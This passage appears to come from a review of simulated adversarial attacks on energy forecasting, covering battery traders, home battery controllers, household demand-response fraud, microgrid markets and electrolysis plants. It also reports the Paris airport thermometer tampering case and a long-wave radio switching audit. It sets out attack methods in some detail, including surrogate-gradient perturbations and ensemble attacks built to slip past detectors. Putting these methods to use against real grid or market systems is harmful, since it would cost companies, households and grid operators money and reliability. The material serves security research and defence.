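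## Simulations of intercepted forecasts: batteries, households and market bidders

A false forecast loses money only when somebody acts on it. Several research groups have therefore simulated how false forecasts affect trades, electricity bills or battery operation. The simulated attackers differ most in the access they need. One has to tap a trading company's data lines, while another needs only a home energy system through which to misreport planned appliance use, such as that evening's laundry.

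### Imitating a battery trader from outside

Every day, the trader in Cramer's simulation receives 24 hourly residual load forecasts for the next day and commits to 24 hourly trades. The attacker can't see the company's price model or linear optimiser, so they train a surrogate to predict the trades directly from the load forecasts. They use the surrogate's gradients to find changes to the load forecasts that would push the trades towards a constant, the trader's historical average. They make those changes in a single FGSM step and send the altered forecasts on to the company. Cramer chose a constant as the target because a battery earns less when its trades don't respond to prices.

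A surrogate of the whole process also gives the attacker a usable gradient. The real process rarely does, because a linear optimiser responds to prices in jumps. If the forecast is €40 at noon and €60 at 7 pm, the battery charges at noon, and it still does if the noon forecast rises to €41. The gradient of the trades is therefore zero almost everywhere, and an attacker who tested the real process with tiny changes would usually learn nothing. A surrogate trained on many days captures a smoother relationship, such as the trader buying less at noon, on average, as the noon residual load rises.

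Cramer ran the attack on every day of 2019, with attack rates between 0 and 1. On 1 July, the battery's second charge of the day should have started around noon and continued through the afternoon, when electricity was cheap. Under attack, it started earlier, while electricity was still expensive. At one attack rate, the battery charged between 6 and 7 am, when the price peaked.

Over the year, profits fell with all three price models that Cramer tried. They fell quickly and turned into losses with the two neural networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, but fell much more slowly with a LASSO regression.

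The losses are odd because the attacker was aiming for a constant rate of trading. A battery can't keep buying or selling indefinitely, so a constant rate must be close to zero, and a perfect attack would bring the profit to about zero. The battery probably lost money because the false forecasts still contained price differences, with some cheap and expensive hours in the wrong order, and the optimiser traded on them. An attacker who aimed to reverse the trades might do more damage.

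The simulated trader never reacts, although a real one could compare each day's forecast with the published prices. Many of the attacks were also large. If the attack rate is measured in standard deviations, as in Kortmann and Cramer's later study, nine-tenths of its range is above 0.1, their limit for changes a person would miss.

An earlier study, Cramer's *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, attacked the price forecasts used by a battery and a chlorine plant. The attack aimed to change the forecasts as much as possible, and the battery in particular suffered considerable losses.

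### Why the simpler model lost less

LASSO fits a linear model by minimising the squared forecast errors plus a penalty, λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), on the size of its weights. A large λ shrinks the weights towards zero. Cramer explains that the forecast then consists mostly of its constant term, which an attacker can't change through the inputs. The constant term can differ by hour, so the model can still reproduce the usual daily price pattern.

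Suppose the usual price is €40 at noon and €50 at 7 pm. A cautious model adds €0.50 for each gigawatt of residual load above normal, and a sensitive model adds €3. An attacker raises the noon load forecast by 2 gigawatts and lowers the evening one by 2 gigawatts. The cautious model now predicts €41 and €49, so the battery still buys at noon and sells in the evening. The sensitive model predicts €46 and €44, so the battery sells at noon and buys in the evening.

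On another day, with no attacker, a storm really cuts the evening residual load by 10 gigawatts. The sensitive model predicts €20 for the evening, so its trader correctly sells at noon instead. The cautious model still predicts €45, so its trader misses the better price at noon. This would explain why Cramer's LASSO trader earned significantly less than the others when nobody attacked.

Cramer concludes that accuracy and robustness trade off against each other. That holds for these three models, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of model type from that of penalty strength. With a smaller λ, the same regression would respond more to its inputs, and would probably earn more on ordinary days and lose more under attack. Linear models can still be vulnerable, as in Tang's tests on solar forecasts, where the error of a LASSO model roughly tripled.

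### Could an attacker see the trades?

An attacker can easily read the load forecasts, which Kortmann and Cramer took from the public transparency platform of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Seeing the trades is much harder. Cramer calls it reasonable to assume that the attacker can see them because they are what the attacker wants to influence, but that motive doesn't provide access. Power exchanges publish prices and total volumes but generally keep each company's orders confidential, so an attacker would have to break into the company's connection to the exchange or find an insider at a broker.

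Some markets are more open. Australia's market operator publishes the bids of individual generators and large batteries the next day, and the delay wouldn't matter to an attacker who is only gathering training data. But each day provides only one example of how 24 inputs affect 24 trades, so the attacker would collect only 365 examples in a year.

The attacker may not need the trades, because past prices are also public. An attacker could train a price model on much the same data as the company and attach a simple program that buys low and sells high. Chen and colleagues' surrogate for load forecasts worked well when it shared the target's training data. Testing this attack on Cramer's battery would show how much keeping the trades secret protects the company.

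Altering the forecasts is the bigger obstacle. If the company downloads them from a public platform, the attacker has to change the copy on its way to that one company. The company could then detect the change by downloading the data again over another connection. If the attacker falsified the forecasts on the platform itself, every trader would receive the same false figures. Their bids would then move the real price as well, whereas Cramer's simulation uses the actual prices of 2019.

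### Attacks on a battery's controller

Some battery controllers use forecasts directly, without a price model. Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, altered the electricity demand series that such a controller plans with and increased its "control cost" by 8,500%, to 86 times the original. A control cost is not necessarily measured in money. In the linear quadratic regulator, one of the two kinds of controller they studied, it grows with the square of the deviation from the target. If the battery's cost worked the same way, its deviations would have been about nine times as large. Some of their attacks can also leave the optimiser with no workable plan.

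*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) studies attacks on a controller that learned by trial and error to run a home battery. The controller's 31 inputs include current measurements, such as the battery's charge level, and forecasts of weather and prices up to 24 hours ahead. Without an attack, one controller reduced the building's electricity consumption to 0.88 times its level with no controller.

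Standard attacks changed about 99% of this controller's decisions but raised consumption to only 0.91–0.93. Most changes were trivial, such as charging slightly faster. A targeted attack that forced the worst possible decision every hour raised consumption to 3.27, but it needed obvious distortions, including temperatures wrong by several degrees.

The researchers then designed an attack between these extremes, meant only to turn charging into discharging and vice versa. They compared it with a direct attack, and in the comparison most inputs could be changed by up to 5% of their normal range. One controller chose among 20 fixed power levels, while the other could choose any level.

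| Attack and result | 20 fixed levels | Any level |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack: consumption | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| Reversal attack: consumption | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| Direct attack: hours with charging and discharging reversed | 4% | 27% |
| Reversal attack: hours with charging and discharging reversed | 26% | 96% |

The two controllers also learned by different algorithms, so the researchers trained a third, which used the fixed-level controller's algorithm but could choose any level. Under a stealthier attack, with changes of at most 3%, consumption rose by 0.10 for this third controller, 0.09 for the other controller that could choose any level and less than 0.03 for the fixed-level one. The smaller increase therefore seems to come from restricting the choice of levels, which barely reduced performance on unaltered data.

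A statistical test couldn't distinguish the stealthy inputs from the originals by their values, but it clearly could by their changes from one hour to the next. However, the test used a whole year of data and compared the altered inputs with the true ones, which a homeowner wouldn't have.

Broda-Milian and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know the controller's parameters and instead trains an imitation on the controller's past inputs and actions, much as Cramer's attacker does. To cancel the battery's benefit, this attacker had to change inputs by about 13% of their range for the fixed-level controller and 5 to 6% for the other controllers. Random noise of up to 20% did not significantly harm the fixed-level controller.

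This imitation is easier than Cramer's because the charge level is among the inputs. An attacker who reads it in two successive hours can tell whether the battery charged or discharged, without observing its actions separately. Altering the inputs also looks feasible because, as the researchers point out, an intruder on the local network can change messages sent over two common protocols, Modbus and DNP3. Attacking one home battery does little damage, though. Disrupting a grid would take many homes or a very large site, and the simulation did not include a grid.

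### Households that forecast demand they never use

In some proposed pricing schemes, households receive prices from the utility and send forecasts back. *Guarding the Grid* (Dayaratne, Rudolph and colleagues, 2023) simulated such a scheme. The utility announces prices for the next day, and each home's energy system schedules appliances such as the dishwasher within the hours the owner allows. An aggregator adds up the planned demand of all the homes, and the utility raises prices for the times when the total is high. The homes and the utility keep exchanging schedules and prices until both stop changing. The next day, the utility bills everyone at prices based on actual consumption.

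A customer can exploit the gap between planned and actual demand. Suppose the price in cents per kWh is a tenth of the community's hourly demand in kWh, and a customer who wants to run an appliance at 6 pm adds 40 kWh of false demand to that hour.

| Stage | 6 pm | 7 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 200 kWh, 20¢ | 200 kWh, 20¢ |
| Forecast with 40 kWh of false demand | 240 kWh, 24¢ | 200 kWh, 20¢ |
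| Forecast after other homes move 20 kWh | 220 kWh, 22¢ | 220 kWh, 22¢ |
| Actual use and final price | 180 kWh, 18¢ | 220 kWh, 22¢ |

The attacker pays 18 cents instead of 20, and so does everyone else who stayed at 6 pm. The homes that moved pay 22 cents, and some people have run their dishwashers at a less convenient time without any benefit. The community's total bill rises from $80 to $80.80.

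The attack depends on the utility calculating the final bill from a price set by actual demand. If the utility charged the announced price of 22 cents, the attacker would lose money. The utility could also penalize customers who depart from their forecasts, but Dayaratne and colleagues note that an earlier penalty scheme did not fully compensate the victims.

### What the false forecasts earned

Dayaratne and colleagues used data from 168 houses in Austin, Texas, over 92 summer days. They added false demand, increasing it in steps from 0.1% to 5%, and this cut the cost of running the attacker's appliance by an average of 17.7%. Earlier work reported gains of up to 50%. An early version of the attack appeared in *High impact false data injection attack against real-time pricing in smart grids* (2019), by much the same group.

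The 17.7% saving applies to one appliance in a peak period, not to the household's whole bill. If the appliance uses 3 kWh a day at 15 cents per kWh, the attacker saves about 8 cents a day, or $29 a year. A group of customers or a business with large flexible loads would have a stronger motive.

The assumption that an attacker can alter the forecasts is more realistic here than in the battery studies, because customers already control the devices that produce them. Encryption doesn't prevent this attack, since the customer falsifies the forecast before sending it. However, the false demand has to be large enough to move the price. An average home accounts for 0.6% of demand in a community of 168 homes but only 0.006% in one of 16,800, where an attacker would need a hundred times as much false demand for the same effect. That would probably mean hacking other people's devices. Most household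 tariffs also don't work this way, so the attack matters mainly to utilities designing new ones.

### Detecting and correcting the forecasts

To protect the scheme, Dayaratne and colleagues first flag suspicious forecasts of the community's total demand, then find the falsified half-hours and replace their values. A neural network detected 58% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.2% of genuine forecasts. A second detector, which compares each forecast with the closest typical pattern, detected 87% of attacks but raised false alarms on 4.1% of genuine forecasts.

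Attacks made up about 5% of the test data, surely far more than a real utility would face. If one forecast in a thousand were falsified, the second detector would raise about 47 false alarms for every attack it caught.

To correct the suspicious half-hours, the researchers look for a genuine past pattern that matches the rest of the day and copy in its values. The best versions, which also account for how households change their plans between rounds of pricing, removed nearly all of the attacker's gain and raised the community's costs by only 0.5 to 0.7%.

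The method can raise bills for honest customers who plan to use a lot of electricity at an unusual time. If the utility removes their genuine demand from the forecast, that period looks cheap, other customers shift their use to it, and everyone using electricity then pays more. The day before, a genuine peak and a false one can look identical in the community's total.

### Fooling the detector

Detectors that use neural networks are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. In *A Novel Adversarial FDI Attack and Defense Mechanism for Smart Grid Demand-Response*, Zhang and Sikdar calculated false demand forecasts that such detectors would classify as normal. Their attacker trains five surrogate detectors of different types. At each step, the attacker combines the average output of four with the output of the fifth and changes the forecast in the direction most likely to mislead all five.

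The attacker also keeps total daily demand nearly unchanged by subtracting the average change from each half-hour's change. For example, changes of +3, +1 and −1 kilowatts average +1, so the attacker applies +2, 0 and −2 instead.

The strongest version succeeded in an average of 76% of attempts against three detectors that the attacker had not used as surrogates. Against one of these, an existing detector from Dayaratne's group, it succeeded in 57% of attempts. Attacks calculated on a single surrogate succeeded only 36% of the time on average, although one surrogate, a radial basis function network, gave a success rate of 74%. Four others gave rates of 17 to 36%. The main advantage of combining surrogates is therefore that the attacker doesn't have to guess which one will work. The combined attack also changed total demand less, by 9 kilowatts instead of 56.

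Zhang and Sikdar counted an attack as successful if the detector missed a forecast in which at least one half-hour was too high by more than 0.1% of total demand. They didn't run these forecasts through the pricing scheme. The attacks raise forecast demand in arbitrary half-hours, so many of them might not make electricity cheaper when the attacker wants to use it.

The attack also needs more access than the original fraud. A customer can easily add demand to their own forecast, but this attack adjusts the community's total up and down throughout the day, and someone with access to only one house couldn't lower the neighbours' demand. In the first version of the work, *Ensemble and Transfer Adversarial Attack on Smart Grid Demand-Response Mechanisms* (2022), Zhang and Sikdar assume that the attacker controls some households' data or has hacked into the network that carries the total.

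Retraining the detectors reduced the success rate to 18% in the best case. But the researchers appear to have reused attacks calculated on the five original surrogates, and an attacker who added a retrained detector to those surrogates might succeed more often.

### False data for other bidders

Larger market participants could attack one another. *Adversarial attacks in demand-side electricity markets* (Melendez and Matamala-Aguayo, 2025) models a market of microgrids, which are small local networks that can generate some of their own electricity. Each microgrid optimises its own plan, while the market links their decisions. In the model, some microgrids secretly change the input data of other microgrids or of the system operator.

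Melendez and Matamala-Aguayo consider two kinds of false plan. Suppose a microgrid needs 100 kWh and will get 30 from its solar panels, so it should buy 70. If an attacker lowers the solar forecast to 20, the microgrid buys 80, which meets its needs but costs more than necessary. If the attacker raises the forecast to 40, the microgrid buys 60. This plan looks cheaper than the best possible one, but it leaves the microgrid 10 kWh short. The researchers choose changes that make either kind of plan look convincingly optimal.

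In simulations, microgrids could artificially lower their consumption by up to 12% without triggering alarms. They could lower it by a further 14 to 22%, depending on how the market's observable data were monitored. More solar generation could reduce the attacks' impact but also brought new risks.

"Without triggering alarms" refers only to the alarms in the model. An attacking company would also need access to its competitors' forecasts, which taking part in the market doesn't provide. It would have to break into their systems or those of a supplier they share, such as a forecasting vendor. But a competitor has a clearer motive than Cramer's attacker, who gains nothing in the simulation when the battery trader loses money.

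## Simulations of factories that schedule by price forecasts

Suppose a plant has to run for two of the next four hours, using 1 megawatt-hour in each. The true prices are €40, €60, €90 and €50, so the cheapest choice is to run in hours 1 and 4, for a total of €90. The table shows what happens if the managers receive either of two false forecasts.

| Forecast | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Average error | Plant runs in | True cost |
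|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prices | €40 | €60 | €90 | €50 | €0 | Hours 1 and 4 | €90 |
| Every price raised by €30 | €70 | €90 | €120 | €80 | €30 | Hours 1 and 4 | €90 |
| Prices mirrored around their mean of €60 | €80 | €60 | €30 | €70 | €30 | Hours 2 and 3 | €150 |

Both false forecasts have a mean absolute error of €30. The first has a decision loss of zero, while the second leads to the most expensive schedule possible and a decision loss of €60.

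The uniform increase does no harm because it adds €60 to the forecast cost of every possible schedule. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (Mukherjee and Panda, 2026) shows that a uniform increase is harmless for any load that must buy a fixed amount of energy over the day. It can do some harm to a battery trader, because a battery loses some energy. A battery that returns 90% of what it takes in can buy 10 megawatt-hours and sell 9, so adding €30 to every price lowers the forecast profit by €30. That may be enough to make the trader skip a worthwhile trade.

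A uniform increase in forecast prices can also raise a factory's energy costs if the market has a price cap and the managers lower any forecast above the cap to the cap itself. In an example from Mukherjee and Panda, a plant must buy one unit of energy in one of two periods, at a true price of 5 or 10, and the cap is 10. A forecast of 12 and 17 is 7 too high in both periods but still leads the plant to buy in the cheaper one. If the managers lower both forecasts to 10, the periods look equally good, and the plant may pay 10 instead of 5. This matters in India, where prices often reach the cap, but not in the German market, where they don't reach the limits.

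### Why small errors often cost nothing

Engineers can describe most of a plant's limits with linear equations and inequalities. The schedules that meet all these limits form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. The cost is also linear, so there is always a cheapest schedule at a corner, and linear programming is the search for it. If the plant in the example can also run at part load, the polytope is an octahedron, and its six corners are the six ways to choose which two of the four hours to run at full load.

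A false price forecast doesn't change this shape, because the plant's equipment is the same. It can only make a different corner look cheapest, if it alters the prices enough. The next table shows the most harm an attacker could do in the four-hour example by moving each forecast price up or down by a limited amount.

| Largest change to any price | Worst schedule the attacker can cause | Extra cost |
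|---|---|---|
| Less than €5 | Hours 1 and 4 (no change) | €0 |
| €5 to €10 | Hours 1 and 2 | €10 |
| €10 to €20 | Hours 2 and 4 | €20 |
| €20 to €25 | Hours 1 and 3 | €40 |
| More than €25 | Hours 2 and 3 | €60 |

If the attacker can change each hour's price by less than €5, they can't make hour 2 look cheaper than hour 4, so the plant loses nothing. Just above €5 they can, but the true prices of those two hours are only €10 apart. Small changes to a forecast can only swap hours with similar prices, which costs the plant little. Mukherjee and Panda prove more generally that the cost of a wrong forecast can't exceed the sum, over all hours, of the price error times the change in the schedule.

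They measure that cost against a perfect forecast, as Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, also do in order to train models on the cost of decisions. Write p for the true prices, f for the ordinary forecast, f′ for the altered one, and w(·) for the schedule that looks cheapest under a given forecast. Then

- regret = p·w(f) − p·w(p), the cost of not knowing the prices in advance, and
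- decision loss = p·w(f′) − p·w(f), the cost of the attack.

Decision loss, unlike regret, can be negative, because the ordinary forecast is also wrong and an altered forecast may happen to lead to a better schedule.

Forecast error can also be a poor guide to cost when there is no attacker. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, found that the usual error measures, RMSE and MAE, were only weakly correlated with a battery's revenue. Matching the shape of the day's prices mattered more. Zareipour, Canizares and Bhattacharya (2010), in *Economic Impact of Electricity Market Price Forecasting Errors*, scheduled two very different industrial loads with imperfect forecasts, compared the costs with those under a perfect forecast, and found that the loads differed in their sensitivity to forecast errors. According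 to the review *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), researchers still have no standard procedure for measuring a forecast's economic value.

### Two attacks on a German price forecast

In the four-hour example, the attacker writes the false prices directly. Kortmann and Cramer tested a harder case, in which the attacker can alter only the data that go into the price forecast. They used hourly German data for 2023 and 2024 and kept November 2024 for the test. They trained a convolutional network with 374,000 parameters on the other 23 months to forecast prices. Those months include December 2024, which came after the test month, so the forecasts may be slightly better than a company could have made at the time.

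In the formulas, the attacker can change the previous day's prices as well as the load, wind and solar forecasts, although a company could check those prices against its own bills. Each attack takes ten gradient steps, and each step is 13% of the largest change allowed, so an input can reach its limit in eight steps.

For the untargeted attack, the researchers pushed the price forecast away from the model's original output. For the mirror attack, they set each hour's target by reversing its deviation from the day's mean price and tripling it. On a day with a mean price of €60, an hour forecast at €80 gets a target of 60 − 3 × 20 = €0, whereas an exact mirror image would be €40. The tripling does not change the first step, because the gradient has the same sign either way. It matters only with large budgets, where it keeps the attack going after the forecast has reached an exact mirror image.

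The untargeted attack changed the forecasts two to three times as much as the mirror attack, measured by both mean squared and mean absolute error. But when the researchers used the altered forecasts to schedule production and calculated the cost of each schedule at the true prices, the mirror attack led to higher costs.

### What a flexible plant lost

The first plant is hypothetical. It normally runs at 1 megawatt, can drop to half power, and can store three hours of normal production. Kortmann and Cramer varied its spare capacity, meaning how far it can go above normal power, from 5% to 50%. With 5% spare capacity, the plant can run at half power for about two hours a day, because running 5% above normal for the other 22 hours makes up 1.1 megawatt-hours. Compared with constant production, scheduling with unaltered forecasts cut the plant's electricity bill by 3.2% with 5% spare capacity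 and by 8.3% with 50%.

With an attack budget of 0.1 standard deviations, the largest the researchers consider stealthy, the plants kept about 90% of these savings. With a budget of 0.5, the mirror attack eliminated the savings of the most flexible plants, while every plant kept more than 70% of its savings under the untargeted attack.

Kortmann and Cramer explain the difference by the geometry of linear programmes. They argue that the untargeted attack, which mostly shifts the whole price profile, is less likely than the mirror attack to move the solution to another corner of the feasible region. They add, correctly, that scaling all the prices doesn't change the best schedule, but this doesn't explain why a shift is harmless. A shift is harmless here because, as in the four-hour example, the plant has to use the same amount of energy every day.

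To check the explanation, they measured how much of the optimal basis changed. The basis is the set of variables that identifies the corner where the solution lies. The mirror attack changed more of it than the untargeted attack did, and larger budgets changed more of it. At a budget of 0.5, about 45% of the basis changed for the most flexible plant and about 5% for the least flexible. The result supports the explanation, but it is a poor measure of financial loss because a move to a neighbouring corner may cost almost nothing.

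### Four electrolysis plants, in euros

The researchers also modelled four real types of plant that use electricity to drive a chemical reaction, making copper, chlorine, aluminium and hydrogen. At constant output, each plant would have paid between €193,000 and €8.2 million for electricity in November 2024. Scheduling by the unaltered forecast saved 4% to 11% of that. The table shows how much the mirror attack added to each plant's bill for the month and what share of the savings remained.

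| Plant | Savings without attack | Extra cost at ε = 0.05 | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.5 | Savings kept at ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 15 MW | €81,000 | €1,200 | €2,900 | €60,400 | 96% | 25% |
| Chlorine, 2.3 MW | €9,000 | €100 | €600 | €8,000 | 93% | 11% |
| Aluminium, 90 MW | €305,000 | €3,500 | €16,800 | €401,500 | 94% | −32% |
| Hydrogen, 100 MW | €896,000 | €10,100 | €40,900 | €785,500 | 95% | 12% |

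All four plants kept more than 90% of their savings under the stealthy attack. The hydrogen plant lost the most money, about €1,400 a day, which is less than 0.6% of its bill. With the largest attack budget, only the aluminium plant would have done better to produce at a constant rate. Its savings turned into losses at budgets above 0.375.

The losses grow much faster than the budget. For the hydrogen plant, doubling the budget from 0.05 to 0.1 quadrupled the loss, and a further fivefold increase multiplied it by 19. The four-hour example suggests that this happens because a larger budget lets the attacker move more of the production and move it between hours whose true prices are further apart.

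Unlike the other plants, the hydrogen plant can shut down completely. This adds yes-or-no decisions to the scheduling problem, so the possible schedules no longer form a single polytope. The largest mirror attack changed more than 10% of these decisions, compared with about 7% for the untargeted attack. The pattern was much the same as for the other plants, and the researchers found no sign that being able to shut down made the plant more vulnerable.

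### Does flexibility make a plant more vulnerable?

Attacks on price forecasts cost a more flexible plant more euros, but not a larger share of its savings. When Kortmann and Cramer varied the spare capacity of their hypothetical plant, it kept almost the same share of its savings at every level, at least up to an attack budget of about 0.25. This makes sense because a plant that can move five times as much production into cheap hours can also be misled into moving five times as much into expensive ones.

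The stealthy attack would therefore change little for a company deciding whether to invest in flexibility. If each plant keeps 90% of its savings, the most flexible plant still saves about 7.5% of its bill under attack, and the least flexible about 2.9%. The ranking reverses only at attack budgets above 0.35, where the more flexible plants had higher bills.

### Winter and summer

The researchers repeated the test for every month of 2024, retraining the price model each time and using the plant with 50% spare capacity. Scheduling saved more in summer than in winter, and the savings also held up better under attack in summer. Even the mirror attack with a budget of 0.5 left some of the summer savings, but it reduced the winter savings to around zero.

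Kortmann and Cramer attribute this to solar power, which makes electricity cheap around midday in summer, a pattern that was hard for the attack to reverse. If the solar forecast has a standard deviation of 12 gigawatts, for example, a budget of 0.5 allows a change of 6 gigawatts. That would remove most of a winter midday peak of 10 gigawatts but only lower a summer peak of 40 gigawatts to 34.

November falls in the more vulnerable half of the year, so multiplying the euro figures by twelve would probably overstate a year's losses. However, the monthly comparison used the largest attack budget, so it is unclear whether the seasons differ as much under an attack small enough to be stealthy.

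### How firm is the 90% figure?

The finding that plants keep 90% of their savings depends on how large a change is assumed to go unnoticed. The researchers set this limit at 0.1, based on graphs of a single day, 29 November 2024. If busy staff would also miss changes of 0.2, the losses could be about four times as large, judging by how they grew between 0.05 and 0.1. The plants would then lose roughly a fifth of their savings. But an automatic check against a second copy of the data could catch even a change of 0.01.

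The figure also comes from a single price model. In the battery and wind power studies, robustness varied so much between models that another company's model could be much more robust than this one, or much less.

The simulation also assumes that a plant buys all its electricity in the day-ahead auction and sticks to its schedule. Real managers see the true prices as soon as the auction ends, often many hours before production starts. They could then sell some of the electricity they bought for expensive hours and buy more for cheaper hours on the intraday market, where companies trade closer to delivery. This might recover much of the loss, but if managers relied on intraday price forecasts, an attacker could falsify those too. Kortmann and Cramer name intraday markets as a subject for future work.

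The limit most likely to make the attacks look too weak is the mirror target. The simulated attacker knows everything about the price model but makes no use of the plant's limits, so this is a worst case for the price model only. In the four-hour example, the mirror changes prices by up to €60. An attacker who knows that the plant needs only two hours can do the same damage with much smaller changes:

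- raise hour 1 from €40 to €66,
- leave hour 2 at €60,
- lower hour 3 from €90 to €64, and
- raise hour 4 from €50 to €65.

The plant again runs in hours 2 and 3 and pays €150. The average error is now about €17 instead of €30, and no price changes by more than €26. A real attacker would still have to find weather and load data that produce this forecast, which may not be possible within the budget.

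Kortmann and Cramer expect that better targets could cause larger losses. An obvious next step is to calculate the perturbation from the cost of the decision itself but, as with the battery, the jumps between schedules give the attacker no useful gradient. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, solved this problem by using smoothed versions of the decision problem. Farhat tested one attack designed to raise the forecast error and another designed to raise the regret, on tasks that include choosing the most valuable half-hours in Irish electricity market data. Nobody has yet tested an attack designed to raise regret on the electrolysis plants.

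The simulation counts only the plant's own costs and takes market prices as fixed. But a 100-megawatt plant that runs harder in expensive hours adds to demand when the grid is likely to be short of cheap power, and several large plants using the same false data could push prices up for everyone.

### Why the battery seemed to fare worse

Cramer's battery trader went from profits to losses with both neural networks, while the factories kept most of their savings under the stealthy attack. Part of the contrast comes from how the two studies present their results. An idle battery earns nothing, so any bad trade shows up as a loss, whereas a factory buys electricity anyway and a bad schedule only reduces its savings. The aluminium plant's result at a budget of 0.5 is equivalent to a battery trading at a loss. The battery study also covers attack rates up to 1, twice the largest in the factory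 study.

There may also be a real difference. In Cramer's earlier study, a battery also fared worse than a chlorine plant under the same kind of attack. Neither that study nor the later ones tested why, so the explanations below are inferences.

A false forecast can make a battery trade when it should not trade at all. Suppose the true price is €50 per megawatt-hour all day, but the forecast shows €40 in the morning and €60 in the evening. A factory that loses no efficiency by moving some production to the morning pays the same as it would have otherwise. A battery that returns 90% of its energy buys 10 megawatt-hours for €500 and sells 9 for €450, so it loses €50. Mukherjee and Panda point out that forecast errors can exaggerate price differences within the day, which leads to too much trading even without an attack.

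The year of the price data may also matter. Cramer used prices from 2019, when German electricity was much cheaper and there was less solar power to push prices down at midday. When prices differ less between hours, a smaller forecast error is enough to put the hours in the wrong order. The weaker winter results in the factory study fit this explanation, but confirming it would require testing the battery on 2024 prices.

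A battery is more flexible than an aluminium plant, since it can switch from buying to selling electricity while the plant can't go below 75% of its normal power. That would explain larger losses in euros, but not why the battery lost a larger share of its profit, because in Kortmann and Cramer's tests flexibility made almost no difference to the share of savings lost under small attacks.

The comparison is also uncertain because the two attackers used different methods. The attack on the battery used a surrogate model and a single step, which should have made it weaker, but the surrogate also let the attacker target the trades directly instead of the price forecast. If this was the main reason for the battery's larger losses, factories would be more vulnerable than the 90% figure suggests. Researchers could test this by running the same attack, with the same budget, on a battery and a factory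 that use the same price model in the same year.

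## Incidents and audits of deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers attacked models that they ran themselves and assumed that the attacker could reach the data. Incidents and security audits show what people can reach in practice. Two recent examples are suspected tampering with an airport thermometer and an audit of a radio system that switches power plants and appliances. Neither is known to have involved an adversarial perturbation, meaning a change calculated against a forecasting model, or to have falsified an energy forecast.

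### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

On 15 April 2026, the temperature recorded at the French weather service's station at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and started to fall. It then jumped from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Nine days earlier, the station had recorded a similar evening jump of 4°C. Both times the spike became the day's highest reading, which Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, used to settle bets on Paris temperatures.

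NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who staked $119 on the 15 April temperature and made a profit of $21,398. The odds implied about a 1 in 180 chance of winning. Reports of other winnings vary. For 6 April, Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim give $14,000 in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, while Euronews (2026) puts one user's profit at almost €30,000. dev.ua's *Criminals likely made tens of thousands of dollars at Polymarket*, citing the Guardian, reports that three accounts earned more than $280,000 on 15 April. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than double the usual amount.

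The evidence for tampering is strong, though not conclusive. An analytics firm found that no other station in the area had recorded the second spike. Météo-France, the weather service, inspected the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that the complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and on the sensor data. Bettors joked about a hair dryer or a lighter, but nobody has confirmed how it was done.

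Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly, told Insurance Journal that humidity plunged at about the same time as the temperature rose. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%. The drop suggests that somebody heated the air around the instruments, because editing only the temperature figure in a database would have left the humidity unchanged.

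The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator ANJ. In July, ANJ still said only that sensors "may have been hacked", and there are no reports of arrests or charges. On 16 July it ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, mainly because it considers the site illegal gambling, and Polymarket filed a challenge in August (Polymarket, 2026). Polymarket had already switched its Paris bets to a station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April, but they still depend on a single station.

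### What the same spike would do to a load forecast

The bets depended on the highest reading from one thermometer, which is about the easiest statistic to falsify. Most energy forecasts would dilute a brief spike. A reading that is 5°C too high for 12 minutes raises that station's hourly average by 1°C. If a load model averages ten stations, its temperature input rises by 0.1°C, or about 0.2°F.

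A model that used only this station's daily high would be much more exposed, because the spike raised that high by 3.1°C (5.6°F). Crosier (2026) points out in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* that an extra degree Fahrenheit on a hot summer day can add hundreds of megawatts to a city's demand. On such a day, the first model's error would be a few dozen megawatts, but the second could be wrong by more than 1,000.

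Day-ahead load models rely mainly on forecast temperatures. A false measurement would affect those forecasts only if it got through a weather service's quality checks and data assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues left data assimilation out of their attack on an AI weather model. If used to poison training data, two false highs in three years of daily records would barely change a load model.

The Paris case is better evidence about motive. The attacker in Cramer's battery simulation gained nothing when the trader lost money, whereas a bettor profits directly from the false reading. The same incentive exists wherever a contract pays out on one station's data. Hallali's firm, for instance, certifies parametric insurance, which pays when a measurement passes a set level, without requiring proof of loss.

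Betting markets could also become a source of forecasts. Crosier used prices on Kalshi, another betting exchange, to forecast the next day's high in seven American cities. After the first hour of trading, these forecasts had a root mean square error about 10% lower than the best public forecast. Crosier argues that people should use market forecasts for decisions if they are more accurate, and names electric utilities among the industries that depend on next-day temperatures. But if a utility did so, anyone could push its forecast up or down by placing bets. Because traders bet on the official thermometer's reading, the forecast would also reflect any tampering they expect.

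Amateur weather watchers flagged the first spike the same evening, but the bet still paid out, and the second spike followed nine days later. Someone attacking a day-ahead forecast would likewise need the deception to last only until the operator or trader commits.

### A radio system with no check on the sender

In December 2024, Bräunlein and Melette presented *BlinkenCity*, a security audit of a long-wave radio system that energy companies in Central Europe use to switch equipment on and off. They found that the system sends switching commands without encryption or authentication, so receivers can't distinguish genuine commands from false ones. Receivers also accept false time signals, which can trigger programs at the wrong hour.

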